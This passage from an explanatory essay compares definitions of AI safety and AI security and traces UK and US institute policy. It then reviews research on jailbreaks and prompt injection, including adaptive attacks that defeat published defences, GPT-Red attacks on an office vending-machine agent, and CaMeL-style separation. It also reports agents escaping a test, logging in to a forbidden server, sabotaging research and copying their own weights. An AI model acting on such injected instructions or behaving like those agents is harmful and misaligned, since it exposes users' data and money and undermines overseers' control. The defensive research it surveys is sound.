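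*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a larger study by the same two researchers, covers some of the missing work. It adds papers from AI companies, other research groups and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers, and compares them with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Management by algorithm and the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions received much attention only in the ethics papers, while collusion between agents and tampering with an agent's rewards did so only in the safety papers. Jailbreaking and data poisoning now appear in both groups.

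The safety papers have also become more like the ethics papers over the years, judging by a numerical comparison of titles and abstracts. The fields may be converging, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Co-authorship data also suggest that safety and ethics researchers still mostly publish separately.

### Can a definition this wide set priorities?

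After the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. Fearnley and Habli interpret both men as worrying that a field with so many duties would be overloaded and ill-defined.

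Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a more specific version of this worry, that a broad field would give less priority to preventing catastrophes. They reply that the field would only stop giving this work priority automatically. If preventing catastrophes is the best way to reduce harm, a field that judges projects on their merits will still put it first. They suspect that it is not the best way, in which case automatic priority has been making people less safe.

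This answer shows that a broad field can have priorities, just as a hospital can treat every illness and still see heart attacks before sprained ankles. But doctors largely agree that heart attacks are more urgent, while researchers disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also offer no common scale for comparing a small chance of extinction with thousands of unfair loan decisions. Their definition places both problems in one field, whose researchers would still have to decide which to prioritize.

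Kasirzadeh answers the related objection that talk of extinction usefully concentrates attention and money. She agrees that focus has value, but thinks it does damage when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She also argues that visible short-term successes could help sustain funding for long-term work. That is plausible, though her article gives no evidence that funders behave this way.

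A broad definition also carries political risks. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported in 2024 that someone at an industry meeting feared that grouping content moderation with bioweapons might lead conservatives to see all AI safety as "woke AI". Britain's AI Safety Institute later dropped bias from its remit when it became the AI Security Institute. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety* (2023), Brian Chen of the research organisation Data & Society raised the opposite concern, warning that discussing every harm under the heading of "AI safety" could narrow the debate and change which remedies people consider.

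### The three cases under both views

Under the Safety Conception, research to stop the nerve-agent jailbreak in case A, the hijacking of the email assistant in case B or the forbidden login in case C counts as AI safety, because it aims to reduce harm from an AI system. The work on case B can also be security research, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow fields to overlap. Their definition is therefore little help to a company deciding which team should handle each problem, but they designed it to decide who belongs in a research field.

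Under Khlaaf's distinctions, case A is mainly a safety problem because the chatbot's answers could endanger the public, and testing for such answers is safety work. Case B is mainly a security problem because an outsider manipulates the assistant and exposes confidential files. A thorough safety assessment would still include case B, since Khlaaf counts a threat from an attacker as a kind of hazard.

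For Khlaaf, Case C is a safety problem whatever the agent was "trying" to do. An engineer would ask why the agent could get a working password and why nothing outside the model blocked the login. Khlaaf made a similar argument when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026. In an interview that the institute summarised as *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, Khlaaf blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and said that attributing autonomy or intent to the models helped the company avoid responsibility.

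## The view that AI safety is a matter of national security

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government defined AI safety almost as broadly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini later did. By July 2025, neither Britain nor the United States had a national institute with "safety" in its name, and ministers in both countries justified the institutes' work mainly by the danger that hostile states, criminals and terrorists could misuse AI.

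### The first institutes

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", including deliberate and accidental harms that could be physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious people who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The government acknowledged that people disagree about such terms, and put both subjects within the institute's scope.

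The institute planned to test advanced models in four areas. "Dual-use capabilities" covered how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime or obtain a weapon. "Societal impacts" included manipulation, loss of privacy, biased answers and discrimination. "System safety and security" covered attempts to break a model's safeguards or take its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. "Loss of control" covered a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction.

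National security was part of the plan for the institute from the start. The UK government argued that some of the tests required such sensitive knowledge that only states could run them. The international summit it held that month had a narrower agenda than the institute. The government said the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and noted that bodies such as the OECD were working on other harms.

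The United States launched an institute in the same month, inside the standards agency NIST. In May 2024 NIST published a strategy for it, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Neither principle defines what counts as safety. The National AI Advisory Committee, or NAIAC (2024), a group of executives, academics and others who advise the White House, had discussed that question at a public meeting on 5 March.

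Yudkowsky told Semafor that broadening definitions is "usually foolish". Stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans were different projects, he said, and needed different names. He suspected that bias researchers wanted to end work on preventing extinction by broadening every term for it. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name the risk they meant, such as deepfakes. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that others were narrowing the term "safety". Academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used it broadly, she argued, and Britain's new institute had tried to restrict it to technical problems with future systems.

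Nelson was partly right about Britain. The published definition was very broad, but the institute meant to apply it mainly to the most advanced systems. Simple software for sorting job applications would qualify only if it had a high potential for harm.

NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) agreed with Nelson. "AI safety is expansive", the committee wrote, and it said the term covered both discrimination and chemical, biological or nuclear catastrophes. The committee thought the evidence for catastrophic risks was still largely speculative. It also cited an estimate that 86% of generative AI evaluations measured what a system could do, leaving few that examined how people used it or how it affected society. It advised the American institute not to focus on any single kind of risk.

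One contributor, Janet Haven of Data & Society, had gone further in a statement to senators, dismissing existential scenarios as "the realm of thought experiments and future-casting". One of the scenarios Haven gave as an example, a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure, seemed much less far-fetched by 2026.

The committee's advice had little time to take effect. President Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work.

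### Britain's change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess advanced models. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

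In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he gave fuller reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for instance through a competition that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. The institute would test both open and closed models, whoever had made them, because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". Kyle still included a risk that needs no attacker, telling MPs in a Commons statement on the same day that dangers might come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

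Kyle's two claims look inconsistent because the 2023 plan had promised to test for bias, but bias had not been prominent in the institute's work. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous tasks and jailbreaks. These results support the claim by its chair, Ian Hogarth, in the 2025 announcement that the focus had been on security "from the start". Freedom of speech was not among the four areas in the 2023 plan, and Kyle may have disowned it to answer people who equated AI safety with censorship.

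Kyle also used "security" in a different sense. Under the 2023 definitions, a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon was a safety problem, because it caused deliberate harm, while "AI security" covered only attacks on AI systems. In the institute's new name, "security" mostly means protecting the country from people who misuse AI, so much of the existing work could continue unchanged.

This approach sorts problems by how much they could harm the country, regardless of what failed in the system. The institute would care about a jailbreak that produces nerve-agent instructions (case A) but not about one that produces an insult, although the model may have failed in the same way. The hijacked email assistant (case B) would matter more if it belonged to a government minister. The agent that logs in to a forbidden server (case C) does so without an attacker, but it could still count as a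 national security problem under Kyle's warning about the models themselves.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. AI Now took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of frontier AI. It warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities made such uses a threat to national security. The government had described the partnership only as a way to assess risks, so AI Now's reading of it was partly a prediction.

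In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He objected to treating bias problems and content problems as if they were easy to separate. But he doubted the new names would matter much, because he thought earlier policy had been "largely ineffective anyway".

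### What the British institute did next

The institute's later research mostly supports Kyle's claim that its work would not change. Its May 2025 research agenda covers hacking, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The agenda also includes alignment and "control", which here means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do.

In the same month, Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. People might not be able to check the agent's work unaided, so the proposed remedy is to train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The hope is that each system will learn to expose the other's errors. They set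 out what would have to be true for this training to justify trusting the agent. The problem they studied involves no criminal or foreign state, and it would have fitted easily into the original institute's programme.

The institute also funds outside research on alignment. In October 2026 it published an investigation of alignment failures in one of its tests, during which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

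Some work on societal impacts also continued. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the institute, tested how well 19 language models could change the political views of almost 77,000 people in Britain. They reported that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The 2023 plan had included manipulation, effects on democracy, bias and discrimination, but the last two have no section of their own in the 2025 agenda. The competition that Kyle mentioned supports new ways to reduce bias, but it does not replace testing the leading companies' models for it.

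### America's change of name

On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reasons differed from Kyle's. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also said CAISI would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

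Under Lutnick's list of tasks, CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and help to write security guidelines. It would lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States to dominate international standards. The list mentions neither bias nor loss of control. Loss of control may be missing because the tests were meant for "demonstrable" risks, and in mid-2025 most of the evidence for it came from laboratory tests.

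American officials still treated bias as a policy concern, but they began to mean something else by it. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's partner organisations, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

Carvao later described the renaming as a shift from managing long-term risks with public accountability to prioritising innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a piece for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

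Both descriptions fit CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. The old institute had also studied jailbreaks and prompt injection, but CAISI was now using such tests to compare American models with a rival's. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

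### American policy in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which risks it covers or what a model has to do to pass.

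On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The administration also began to call all AI "super intelligence", a term that researchers normally reserve for AI far more capable than people. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that required the term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not in legal language. CAISI was renamed CAISSI, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same role as in 2025, with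 "SI" in place of "AI".

Changes in who supervises the centre may matter more than its third name in three years. Its director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A week later, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

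ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that some critics feared the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more influence and money. The centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, though it still published other work. NIST was seeking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a user, and it had also issued advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models.

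One example of the centre's focus on national security is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. The test has 600 realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when the models identified a possible danger, they usually answered, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

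The models answered without being tricked. The government wants to know about such answers because a terrorist might use them, but the fault is in how the models weigh risks and benefits. Researchers with no interest in national security would call that a safety or alignment problem.

The companies still do much of the safety work themselves. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

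### Three meanings of "AI security"

Some of the confusion arises because people use "AI security" for three different jobs:

- **Defending AI systems.** A company tries to stop outsiders from manipulating its model, for example through prompt injection or corrupted training data. This is how the British government defined AI security in 2023.
- **Dealing with AI in attack and defence.** Hackers can use a model to find flaws in software, and defenders can use the same model to fix them. Kyle's examples of cyberattacks and weapons mostly concern this sense.
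- **Protecting model weights.** A developer tries to prevent a foreign government, a criminal or an employee from copying its model.

Case B belongs under defending AI systems. An attacker can hijack an email assistant without stealing anything from the company that trained it, so even a perfectly guarded data centre would not help the user. A model that resists every planted instruction could still be easy to steal.

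Governments care about a model's weights because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its chatbot, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

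The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed much more about regulating AI than about preventing its theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. In January 2025, his administration also imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Trump's administration cancelled that rule in May, shortly before companies had to comply, but its AI action plan in July called for the government to work with developers against hackers and disloyal employees.

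In 2026, a practitioner who had worked in Australian defence before founding an AI security company complained that protecting model weights was crowding out the defence of AI systems. When the practitioner began working on attacks against machine learning, many people in AI safety thought the subject was too concerned with existing products. By 2026 they were interested in "AI security", but usually meant stopping China from copying American models. The practitioner feared that they would neglect prompt injection and corrupted training data, which threaten any organisation that uses AI. The practitioner also recalled that in the 1990s governments cited national security when they sought special access to encrypted messages, although criminals could have exploited the same access.

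This is the testimony of one person whose business is defending AI systems. Megan Stifel gives a more mixed picture in *Securing the Frontier*, writing that after ChatGPT's release many cybersecurity specialists worried about the security of AI companies and their models, as well as the use of AI by attackers and defenders. Official documents don't show the neglect either, since Lutnick's list of tasks begins with better security for AI systems. But they don't show how much money or staff time each task receives, which is what the complaint is about.

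### European and Chinese usage

The European Union kept both words in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code's "Safety and Security" chapter, which is for developers of the most powerful models, names four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Kyle's institute works on all four. But the chapter is part of a wider legal scheme, and other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination.

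In the chapter, safety measures include filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse certain requests, and they have to withstand jailbreaks. Security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The code therefore puts case A under safety, unlike many security specialists. *For Policy’s Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who comments on European AI rules, instead lists preventing jailbreaks under security. The lawyer posted it partly because people in policy discussions kept confusing the terms.

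The code also requires security measures against insiders to cover a model that might copy its own weights out of the company. A security team would guard against this much as it guards against a dishonest employee, although the cause would be the kind of misbehaviour that alignment researchers study.

Chinese policy uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, covers biased outputs, adversarial attacks, stolen models, help with making weapons and possible loss of control. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. The British institute's old and new names, AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute, both translate naturally into everyday Chinese as the institute for AI *anquan*.

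## Whether attacks succeed because of the model or the system around it

The positions on prompt attacks lead to different predictions about what will stop them. If attacks succeed because training never properly taught a chatbot whose wishes to serve, better training should stop them, including new ones nobody anticipated during training, and prompt attacks will look like an alignment problem. But if language models are "inherently confusable", as David C of the NCSC put it, even better-trained models should keep failing against anyone who tries hard enough. Prompt attacks will then look like a security problem, because the only reliable defence will be to limit what a model can do.

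A remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. A shop can stop a dishonest cashier from stealing by locking the till, even though the till did not make the cashier dishonest. Still, researchers can test remedies much more easily than they can find out what a model was "trying" to do, and a company needs to know which remedy to pay for.

"The system around the model" also covers two different kinds of protection, filters and permissions. Filters are meant to detect malicious text, and most are trained models themselves. They have tended to fail in the same way as trained models. Permissions are limits that ordinary software enforces, whatever the text contains. Strict permissions have held up better than filters, but they have stopped agents from finishing many of their tasks.

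### Early attacks on aligned models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether alignment training survives inputs designed to defeat it in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They attacked three open models: GPT-2, which was not trained as a chatbot; a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to avoid harm; and Vicuna, which had alignment training. An automated search changed up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) to make the model produce a chosen piece of toxic text. When the altered tokens came after the user's question, the better of two search methods succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, 61% against LLaMA and 8% against Vicuna.

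The 8% may have reflected weak searches rather than effective alignment training. When Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which they knew a successful input existed, the searches still failed to find it. Models that also accepted images were easy to attack through them, because a search can adjust an image in tiny steps but has to replace a whole token at a time in text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would eventually work as well on text.

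Andy Zou and colleagues largely confirmed this a month later. They used open models to find strings of text that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse, and many of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. This suggests a weakness that many models share, rather than a mistake in one company's product.

Carlini and colleagues thought the alignment techniques of the time were unlikely to remove the risk, because they did not specifically account for inputs that someone had optimised. That left open whether training that did account for them would work.

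### Teaching a model whose instructions count

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every command with full privileges, even commands from strangers. The researchers tried training GPT-3.5 to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict, using three levels of privilege and artificial examples of conflicts. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this was the first training-based response to the problem.

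The idea of ranking instructions by their source comes from computer security. An operating system blocks a forbidden command every time, whereas a trained model has only learned a tendency to ignore one. That tendency also depends on software outside the model, which labels each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training makes a model give more weight to anything with a privileged label. The training therefore helps an attacker who can get such a label onto their own text or imitate one convincingly. Security requires correct labelling even when a model has learned the ranking well.

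Anthropic concentrated on jailbreaks and put filters around its model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one filter that checks what the user sends and another that checks the answer as the model produces it. The developers write rules about which content to allow and forbid, then use them to generate artificial training examples for the filters. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and retrain the filters. The filters were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions.

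*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer may look harmless on its own. To save computing power, a lightweight check runs first, and a more computationally intensive one runs only on what the first flags. Some of the checks are probes, which read the model's internal activity instead of its text. A probe is a safeguard outside the model's training, but it depends entirely on the model's internals, so it is hard to classify as part of either the model or the system around it.

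### Retesting twelve published defences

By 2025 many researchers had reported defences that stopped nearly all attacks. They had mostly tested them on fixed sets of old attacks, or with automated searches not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. Their automated methods repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and kept what worked, using a lot of computing power. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

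| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully optimised warning to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
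| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These results count against training and filters about equally. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notices, so a filter could not have blocked them without also blocking much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still thought filters were useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also warned against comparing the figures between defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure where they could.

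Which field seems to have solved prompt injection can depend on the attacker used in the test. Meta SecAlign let through 2% of a standard set of attacks, which would make prompt injection look like an alignment problem that training had nearly fixed. Against an adaptive attacker it let through 96%, which makes the same training look almost useless. A fair comparison of training and system limits therefore has to test both against equally determined attackers.

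Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing language models has "more in common with the field of computer security" than with earlier research on adversarial examples. A simple program could usually find better image attacks than any person, but people still found better text attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. One well-known automated method needed 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a string of 20 tokens.

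That conclusion is about how to test a defence, and it does not show that system limits work better than training. None of the 12 defences strictly separated a user's commands from untrusted data.

### Separating commands from data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does separate them. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, it splits the agent's work between two language models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short computer program. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material and extracts whatever the program needs, but cannot change which steps the program takes.

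In case B, where a user asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, the program might fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the result. Hidden text in a message might fool the quarantined model, but it could not make the assistant forward files, because the program has no step that does so. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes it as structurally impossible for an attack to add such steps under this design.

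The attacker can still corrupt the data that legitimate steps use. If the user asks the assistant to pay the latest bill, the program has to make a payment using an account number from an email. An attacker who controls the email can supply a different account number. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its origin and applies rules about which actions may use which values.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested these protections by adding 108 data-corrupting attacks to 96 user tasks. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% with the two models separated but no data tracking. Normal tracking lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the software lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Strict tracking, which also covered indirect influences, stopped every attack. However, writing complete rules is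 much harder in real use than in a test, according to the paper.

Strict rules also stop agents from completing tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the drop in tasks CaMeL completes "comparatively modest", but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL finished only 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its rules switched on. Another design, TypeGuard, fell from 15 of 21 tasks to 8 when its developers turned on similar rules, and CaMeL completed 7 of the same 21. TypeGuard's developers explained that many tasks require information to move in ways that no secure rule would allow, and suggested asking the user to confirm those steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a design that lets a program approve specific pieces of untrusted data for use. This design completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL but gave up some security.

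Agents are also easy to hijack on the tasks that strict designs struggle with. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by how much the user specified. A user might state an action and all its details, state the action but leave the details to a document, or tell the agent to do whatever the document asks. Attacks succeeded much more often on requests of the last kind. A security rule cannot easily distinguish an attacker's instructions from legitimate ones if the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds.

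Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using an adaptive automated attacker that saw only whether each attempt succeeded. On one small model, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take, did the same against adaptive attacks. This supports the security position, though Ma and colleagues also count as "system-level" some defences that train a model to ignore instructions in data. Their finding that system-level defences often held up is therefore partly evidence about training.

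### Training against an attacker that learns

Nasr and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training had made image models meaningfully more robust, but only when the search for new attacks continued during training. OpenAI has since applied the idea to language models on a very large scale.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack a varied group of other models while those models learned to defend themselves. In a typical exercise, the attacker could alter one item the defender was about to read, such as an email or a web page, and could test several versions before choosing one. The attacker earned a reward if the defender did something forbidden. The defender earned a reward for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it could not earn it by refusing everything. The training used roughly as much computing power as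 the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than a list of known tricks by training it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also kept whole collections of tasks out of the training, including all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. New attacks that GPT-Red made in scenarios from an earlier public competition succeeded less than 4% of the time. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the attacks people had written for that competition.

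This is the best evidence for the training side, because GPT-5.6 resisted many unfamiliar attacks without safeguards outside the model. But some of the hardest attacks still succeeded about half the time, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red also helped both train and test GPT-5.6, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than human competitors had in the same scenarios, so Nasr and colleagues' observation that people were better attackers was out of date within a year, at least for this kind of test. Their advice to use adaptive attacks still applies, and these attacks are now easier to automate.

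In a more realistic trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included false details suggesting that the message came from a trusted administrator. Better training might have made the agent more likely to refuse, but ordinary software that checked the sender's identity could have blocked the request even if the agent had accepted it.

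### How a 1% success rate grows

A 1% success rate matters more as the number of attempts grows. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 attempts and about 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the defence could let through only about one attempt in 10,000.

A success rate of one per cent is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, participants also had to keep the user from noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. They had an advantage over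 most real attackers because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Treating attempts as independent can exaggerate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 in a test with stronger attacks. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

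The most likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If half of an agent's tasks are impossible to hijack and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success, the average is still 1%. But after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have hijacked only about 43% of them, because attempts on the impossible half always fail. To judge how exposed it is, a company therefore needs to know which tasks an attacker can never hijack, as well as the average success rate.

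An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can avoid this limit by sending the same message to many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email that reaches a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the assistants that read it obey, ten people lose their files.

### Attack rates in 2026

Published success rates fell sharply in 2026, at least on fixed sets of attacks. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark built from the best attacks in its competitions. In September, Anthropic reported that attackers on this benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports 8.5% after 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results don't isolate the effect of the models' training, because OpenAI tested a version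 with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic switched off its special protections against injection but left on its filters for dangerous requests.

Anthropic warns in its card that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, and reports harder tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan. A new version of Shade practised on 40 coding scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes that look for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

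| Model (using extended reasoning) | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the model and the system around it. Without probes, the success rate ranged from 19% to 91% across models from the same company. Probes cut the rate by about four-fifths for Opus 5 but much less for Sonnet 5. Even with probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

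In the Fable 5.1 test, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests about hacking passed about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against one kind of attack had therefore made the product more vulnerable to another. Fable 5.1's training probably helped a lot, but the filters did not choose requests at random, so those it answered itself may have been easier to resist.

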